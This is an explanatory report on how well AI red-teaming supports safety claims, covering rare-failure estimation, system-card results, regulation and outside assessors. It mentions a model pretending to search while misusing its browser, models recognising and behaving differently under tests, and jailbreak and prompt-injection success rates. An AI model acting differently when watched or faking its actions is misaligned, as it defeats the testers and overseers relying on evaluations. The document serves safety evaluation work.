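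The worst error for GPT-5.4 was much larger. The researchers predicted that it would use its browser as a calculator while pretending to search in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2 per 100,000. Across all 20 kinds of misbehaviour, their predictions for GPT-5.4 were no better overall than assuming that the rates hadn't changed since the previous model, though they were better where rates had changed substantially.

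Williams and colleagues also acknowledge that a simulation of one million conversations would probably miss a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million. The chance of missing it is about 90%. Because the method reuses old conversations, it also can't show what a determined attacker would do after seeing the new model's replies.

### Models that recognise a test

Finding no failure is less informative if the model behaves better when it recognises a test. Most tests are easy to recognise. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts, it labelled at least 98.9% of the transcripts in each group of traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. It often relied on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions.

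According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), the evidence is mixed on whether this changes behaviour. One study it reviews found that open models that mentioned being tested behaved much the same anyway, while another found that reasoning about being tested made models less likely to act covertly. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites work in which the effect varied in size and direction.

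In experiments with 37 open models, *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) found that outright refusals fell by 5.8 percentage points when requests were framed as hypothetical. But hypothetical framing is also a common jailbreak, so the drop doesn't isolate the effect of models recognising a test.

Some testers already discount clean results when a model seems to recognize that it is being tested. According to an Anthropic system card quoted in *igor ivanov's shortform*, the evaluation company Apollo Research found no egregious misalignment in preliminary tests of a model. But the model so often mentioned being tested that Apollo didn't think it could learn much without substantial further experiments. A positive control, in which testers run the same test on a model known to be unsafe, doesn't solve this problem if that model fails openly and the real target would not.

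Attackers also improve, so a test that finds no failure is evidence about the methods available at the time. Most of the defences that Nasr and colleagues broke had done well in their developers' own tests.

### Predicting failures too rare to observe

Researchers have looked for ways to estimate the rates of rare failures without running millions of trials. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* calculates that plain sampling takes roughly 10 million trials to estimate a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 to within about 10%.

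One approach is to get more than a yes or no from each trial. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measured how likely a model was to give a harmful answer to each query, even when it would normally refuse. They fitted a curve to the ten riskiest queries in a small test and extended it to predict how risky the worst query in a much larger set would be. When they used 900 queries to predict the risk at 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value, which is accurate enough for an early warning but not for a precise safety claim.

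Another approach, importance sampling, makes failures more common and then corrects the estimate to account for the increase. If an altered model gives a certain harmful answer 1,000 times as often as the original, each such answer counts as one thousandth of a failure. Angell and colleagues altered the model's internal activity and could estimate rates of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 responses. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, altered the model's weights instead and tested their method on events as rare as one in a billion. But the altered model may rarely produce some of the original's failures, and the estimate will then usually be too low.

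*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that needs no access to the model's internals. The program selects the prompts that produce the most extreme responses, searches near them for prompts that produce worse responses, and multiplies the probabilities of the successive steps.

| Work | Main result | Main limit for red teaming |
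|---|---|---|
| Jones and colleagues | Forecasts for up to 90,000 queries from 1,000 or fewer | Assumes attackers who don't adapt |
| Angell and colleagues | 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling | Needs access to the model's internals |
| Yang and colleagues | Over 800 times more efficient for events rarer than 1 in 10 million | Small models, and mostly artificial events |
| *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* | Up to 156 times fewer runs | Maths problems, not attacks |
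| Eshra and colleagues | Estimates from as few as 200 evaluations | Artificial prompts that trigger overlong or repetitive answers |

All five methods estimate how often failures occur for a given prompt or a fixed range of prompts. An attacker who learns from refusals keeps changing the prompts, so none of them can replace repeated red-teaming campaigns.

### What to report with a clean result

Kaur proposes a 22-item template for reporting a test that finds no failure, with a separate copy for each category of harm. The table shows the most important items, filled in for an invented test.

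| Item | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Harm and threat model | Help with malware, from a skilled outsider with ordinary access |
| What counts as one trial | A complete campaign by a new tester |
| Independent trials and successes | 5 trials, 0 successes |
| 95% upper bound | 45% chance that another such campaign succeeds |
| Success against a known-unsafe model | 8 of 10 campaigns |
| Success against an acceptable model | 1 of 10 campaigns |
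| Likelihood ratio | Odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of about 1,800 |

The last figure relies on only ten campaigns against the unsafe model. Eight successes out of ten are compatible with a true rate of 49%, which would make the factor about 18. The template also has entries for the correlation between related trials, the distance between test prompts and real use, and the strongest claim the result supports.

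Developers could publish most of this information with little effort, since they already have it. But in nine public reports on leading models, Kaur found only one result given with the exact numbers of both failures and trials, and none given with any information on how far the trials depended on each other.

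## What testing do developers and governments accept as adequate?

The main EU, US and UK texts on red teaming set no minimum number of attacks or maximum success rate, so developers largely decide for themselves when they have tested a model enough. They explain these decisions in the system cards that accompany new models. Current cards contain many red-teaming results, but the units differ between companies and often within a single card.

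### What the system cards count

OpenAI's September 2026 card for GPT-6 Astra gives results from its own automated attackers, Gray Swan and four other outside firms. VentureBeat reports figures from Anthropic's February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6, which separates results by product, number of attempts and safeguards. Damianakis and Psounis cite the figure for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes Beam, the first open-weight model from the company Reflection.

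| Model | Attack | What the figure counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Indirect prompt injection by OpenAI's automated attacker | Queries that the model withstood | 99.79% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1,810 saved prompt injections from Gray Swan's arenas | Chance of at least one success in 15 attempts | 8.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Jailbreaks by four outside firms, using people and programs | Jailbreaks that met OpenAI's severity criteria | None |
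| Claude Opus 4.6 | Prompt injection through a graphical interface, safeguards on | At least one success in 200 attempts | 57.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Prompt injection by an adaptive attacker | Scenarios that the model withstood | 60% |
| Beam | Harmful requests in conversations | Requests that the model refused or redirected | 88.9% |

Results in this table can be soundly compared only between models or settings within the same test, not across rows. Gray Swan's attacks had a 27.0% chance of success within 15 attempts on GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous flagship, compared with 8.5% on Astra. This is good evidence of progress against these attacks, but Astra was tested with its safeguards enabled, so the result describes the protected system, not the model alone. When Opus 4.6 operated a desktop, safeguards lowered the success rate within 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%. In a restricted coding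 environment, the same kind of attack never succeeded in 200 attempts, even without safeguards, so a customer who read only the coding result would badly underestimate the risk of desktop use.

The difference in units doesn't fully explain the gap between the first two rows. If 0.21% of queries succeed, a campaign of 15 queries can succeed in at most about 3% of scenarios (15 × 0.21%). Gray Swan's figure is 8.5%, so its attacks or scenarios were probably harder for Astra to resist. One possible reason is that OpenAI trained Astra against automated attackers, following the approach it developed with GPT-Red, and then measured the improvement with GPT-Red's tests.

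OpenAI also counts success differently across documents. For one experiment, the GPT-Red paper by Wallace and colleagues gives the share of test cases in which at least one attack succeeded, while the GPT-5.6 card gives the share of all queries that succeeded.

The refusal rates published for Beam and Astra can't be used to judge which system is safer, because they measure different things. Beam refused or redirected 88.9% of harmful requests, averaged over conversation turns and many kinds of harm. According to OpenAI, Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of tests that covered only jailbreaks for cyberattacks. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio found that Astra, with safeguards, refused 82.9% of the biology requests it was supposed to refuse, counting evasive answers as refusals. SecureBio and Reflection also publish the share of harmless requests that the model answered (95.3% for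 Astra and 81.5% for Beam). Every refusal rate needs this second figure, because a model that refused everything would have a perfect refusal rate.

Testing budgets are hardly easier to compare. OpenAI reports more than 700,000 A100-equivalent chip hours of automated search for jailbreaks in the GPT-5.6 models and an estimated 200,000 for Astra. The Astra figure covers one measured part of the work and counts only the computing time of the model under attack, not that of the attackers, so the lower number does not mean that Astra had less testing.

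OpenAI itself warns readers against comparing scores from different cards, because its policies, judges and test sets change over time.

Gray Swan's prompt injection tests are the closest thing to a common measure. OpenAI and Reflection both report results from them, and Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 had the lowest attack success rate so far on one of Gray Swan's benchmarks. Developers would have to use the same version of the attacks, the same number of attempts and similar safeguards for the results to rank models fairly. Even then, the tests would reuse saved attacks, which don't adapt to each model.

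Developers rarely separate the results of people and programs. OpenAI has a section on its own automated searches, but the four outside firms combined human expertise with automated methods, and their result doesn't separate the two. One Anthropic card has separate headings for external red teaming, adaptive attackers and a live bug bounty, which rewards people who find weaknesses. Reflection's report covers internal human and automated red teaming under one heading, in less than a page, at the end of a section on third-party testing. Without separate results, nobody can calculate how much the human and automated findings overlap, or use that overlap to estimate what both missed.

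### What result would have stopped a release?

OpenAI gives no pass mark for Astra's robustness results. It judged the severity of the outside firms' jailbreaks in two steps. It first assessed how much policy-violating behaviour a jailbreak could unlock. If the amount was significant, OpenAI then measured how well the jailbroken model performed on a benchmark of software exploits for cyberattacks. The second step makes sense because some jailbreaks degrade a model's performance so much that it is of little use to an attacker.

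The four firms found no jailbreak that met these criteria, though some of their attacks may have succeeded without meeting them. The result is only modest evidence that the safeguards hold. If each firm's work counts as one independent campaign, the 95% upper bound on the chance that another such campaign succeeds is 53%. OpenAI's own red team, which could read the model's reasoning and the internal safeguard policies, found new jailbreaks that produced help with developing exploits. OpenAI added protections against them and released the model.

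SecureBio tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its release on November 17, 2026. According to the *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), SecureBio received access on October 26 and delivered its first findings four days later. With the separate biological filters switched off, an early version of the model rarely refused requests in a test about evading screening. OpenAI then supplied a new version, which refused every request in that test. The versions with full production safeguards had refused them throughout, so the finding concerned one layer of protection, not the whole system. SecureBio delivered its final report four days before the release.

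OpenAI had also noticed that GPT-6.2 was easier to jailbreak than its predecessor, and it adjusted how readily the model refuses high-risk requests. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the plain admission but notes that the change only partly made up for the decline.

In these cases, developers responded to a bad result by repairing the system and releasing it. That can be reasonable if someone attacks the repaired system again with new methods. Google's Frontier Safety Framework also relies on judgement. Once a model reaches certain capability levels, Google reviews a safety case, a structured argument that the risks are acceptable, before launching it externally.

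The clearest example of outside intervention came after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5. In the model's card, Anthropic concluded that breaking its cybersecurity safeguards was "extremely difficult (though not impossible)". The US then imposed export controls in response to a jailbreak technique. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reports that the models returned with a new classifier that blocks this technique in over 99% of cases. That figure covers only one known technique, and a persistent attacker might still get through.

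Anthropic could add a classifier because it runs the model on its own computers. Reflection can't add one to copies of Beam that other people have downloaded and can retrain. A test of the original weights is therefore much weaker evidence of safety for an open-weight model than for a hosted one. A more relevant test would let the attackers retrain the model first.

### What official texts require

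The EU's AI Act is the only one of the main texts with legal force. Article 55 requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate them using state-of-the-art methods, "including conducting and documenting adversarial testing of the model". The Act does not specify how much testing they must do. By default, the systemic-risk category includes any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Violations can bring fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

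The threshold depends on computing power, regardless of how a developer releases the model. Using the usual estimate of six operations per active parameter per token, Beam's initial training took roughly 3 × 10²⁴ operations, about a third of the threshold. Beam also went through four weeks of reinforcement learning on 10,500 advanced chips, which could bring the total above the threshold.

The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is voluntary, but developers who sign it can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories promise "at least state-of-the-art model evaluations" and safety measures that are "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure". They also promise to use independent outside evaluators unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or they have searched and found nobody qualified. The code sets no minimum number of attempts or testers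 and no maximum attack success rate. A regulator could use "state-of-the-art" to reject a test that relied on an old list of public jailbreaks, but would find it much harder to use the phrase to show that 500 attempts were too few and 5,000 enough.

In the US, NIST's guidance is voluntary. Its *Generative AI Profile* (2024) lists many suggested actions, one of which is to "perform AI red-teaming to assess resilience" against attacks such as prompt injection. It also recognises red teams that combine people with AI, and says human-led and AI-led testing may suit different kinds of harm, but it doesn't specify how much of each to use.

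CAISI's guidance on agents is more concrete. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (January 2025), published before CAISI took its present name, describes prompt injection tests on an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time, while the strongest new attack, which red teamers developed for that model, succeeded 81% of the time. Repeating each attack 25 times raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%. The article therefore recommends methods such as adapting attacks to the model, making several attempts, and reporting results for each attacker goal as well as the average. It gives the 25 attempts as an example and does not set a minimum.

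The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for Evaluating Misuse Safeguards of Frontier AI Systems* (2025) set out a procedure in five steps:

1. State what the safeguards have to achieve, and against whom.
2. Describe the safeguards.
3. Collect evidence on whether they are good enough.
4. Plan how to reassess them after release.
5. Justify the conclusion that the evidence and the plan are sufficient.

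This procedure is also voluntary. Its main advantage is that a developer has to state the requirement first, so it can't easily choose one afterwards to fit the results.

ISO and IEC, the international standards bodies, started a project on red teaming, ISO/IEC 42119-7, as part of their AI testing series. Their standards are voluntary unless a law or contract adopts them. But Article 55 of the AI Act refers to "standardised protocols", so an accepted international standard could influence what European regulators expect.

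| Text | What it sets | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | A general standard | Binding for models with systemic risk |
| EU code of practice | General standards and some procedures | Voluntary to sign, and a way to show compliance with the Act |
| NIST's profile | Suggested actions | None |
| CAISI's article on agents | Recommended methods | None |
| UK AI Security Institute's principles | A five-step procedure | None |

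A developer could follow all five texts and still choose its own attack budget and release threshold. In areas such as car safety, by contrast, regulators specify the crash test.

### What outside assessors may see and publish

If regulators let developers decide how much to test, it matters a great deal whether anyone outside the company can check that testing. Until recently, most outside testers had access for a few weeks before a release. The four firms that attacked GPT-6 Astra used a special interface that showed which stage of the safeguards had blocked a request, which helped them look for weak points. SecureBio received several versions of GPT-6.2 Astra with the same underlying model but different safeguards, including an unreleased version with no biological safeguards, so it could tell which layer had failed. An ordinary user could not have done this. SecureBio published its own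 summary on December 2, about two weeks after the release.

The choice of version matters for Anthropic's models too. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two products are the same model, but Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is available to everyone, while organisations must apply to use Mythos. A clean cybersecurity or biology result for Fable is therefore weak evidence about Mythos, and an assessor who wants to know how much the safeguards contribute needs to test both.

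In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six staff of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, access similar to that of employees. It compares them to the examiners whom bank regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

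*Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) describes OpenAI's agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI may redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

| | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI's four assessors |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Similar to an employee's, for six people | Within a scope agreed with each assessor |
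| Publication | Anthropic has no veto | Independent |
| Company's powers | Narrow redactions | Redactions of confidential information, requests for delay |

Both arrangements should make it easier to check a claim such as "no serious jailbreaks found", because someone inside the company may be able to learn how many campaigns it ran and which ones it left out. However, unlike bank examiners, who have legal authority, these assessors depend on an agreement with the company they assess.

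The value of the reports will also depend on what the companies redact. Companies have good reasons to withhold the text of a working jailbreak. Withholding the number of campaigns, the testers' access or the success criterion would do much more damage, because nobody could then tell what a clean result means. Delaying a finding is harmless if it concerns a weakness the company is about to repair, but the delay matters more if customers are deciding whether to use the model.

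### Should regulators set a minimum budget?

A regulator could replace "state of the art" with a required amount of testing, such as 10,000 automated attempts and 200 expert hours for each serious harm. The main argument for this is that an inspector could check whether a developer had done the testing, so a company under pressure to release a model couldn't stop early. A common budget would also remove one reason results from different companies can't be compared. Gray Swan's figures for Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol are useful because both models faced the same number of attempts.

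OpenAI's tests show how a fixed testing requirement can become outdated. On its "Connectors" test of prompt injection, the share of attacks that models withstood rose from 64.9% for GPT-5.1 to 100.0% for GPT-5.5. Yet Wallace and colleagues report that GPT-Red reliably broke models up to GPT-5.5. OpenAI has since dropped the Connectors test because recent models score too highly for it to be informative. If a law had required this test, models that a better attacker could break would still have met the requirement.

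A minimum budget is less rigid than a fixed set of attacks, but it has a similar weakness. Ten thousand attempts by a poor attacker are easy to run and withstand, so a developer who wants to pass has a reason to choose a weak, repetitive program. Chip hours are no better as a unit. OpenAI points out that more efficient attackers such as GPT-Red make testing more effective for the same amount of computing, so a minimum set for last year's attackers may require more computing than this year's need and still allow a weak test. The value of expert hours depends just as much on who the experts are. A legal minimum also tends to become the amount of testing that every developer does.

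These objections count against making a budget the only requirement. They are less persuasive against a low minimum that regulators revise often, because even a crude minimum rules out the worst cases, such as releasing a model after a single afternoon of testing. The SecureBio case shows that four days can be enough to find a significant weakness, but that a developer also needs time to fix it and let the testers check again.

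A better requirement might be to publish the result of a positive control, which is the same test run on a model known to be unsafe. A cheap, repetitive attacker would fail the control however many attempts it made, while an efficient one could pass with fewer. Somebody would have to build new reference models regularly and keep their weaknesses secret, or developers would tune their tests to them. Regulators could combine this with a fixed reporting format, such as Kaur's template for clean results. A duty to publish the number of trials, the testers' access and the success criterion wouldn't go out of date when attackers improve, as a budget would.
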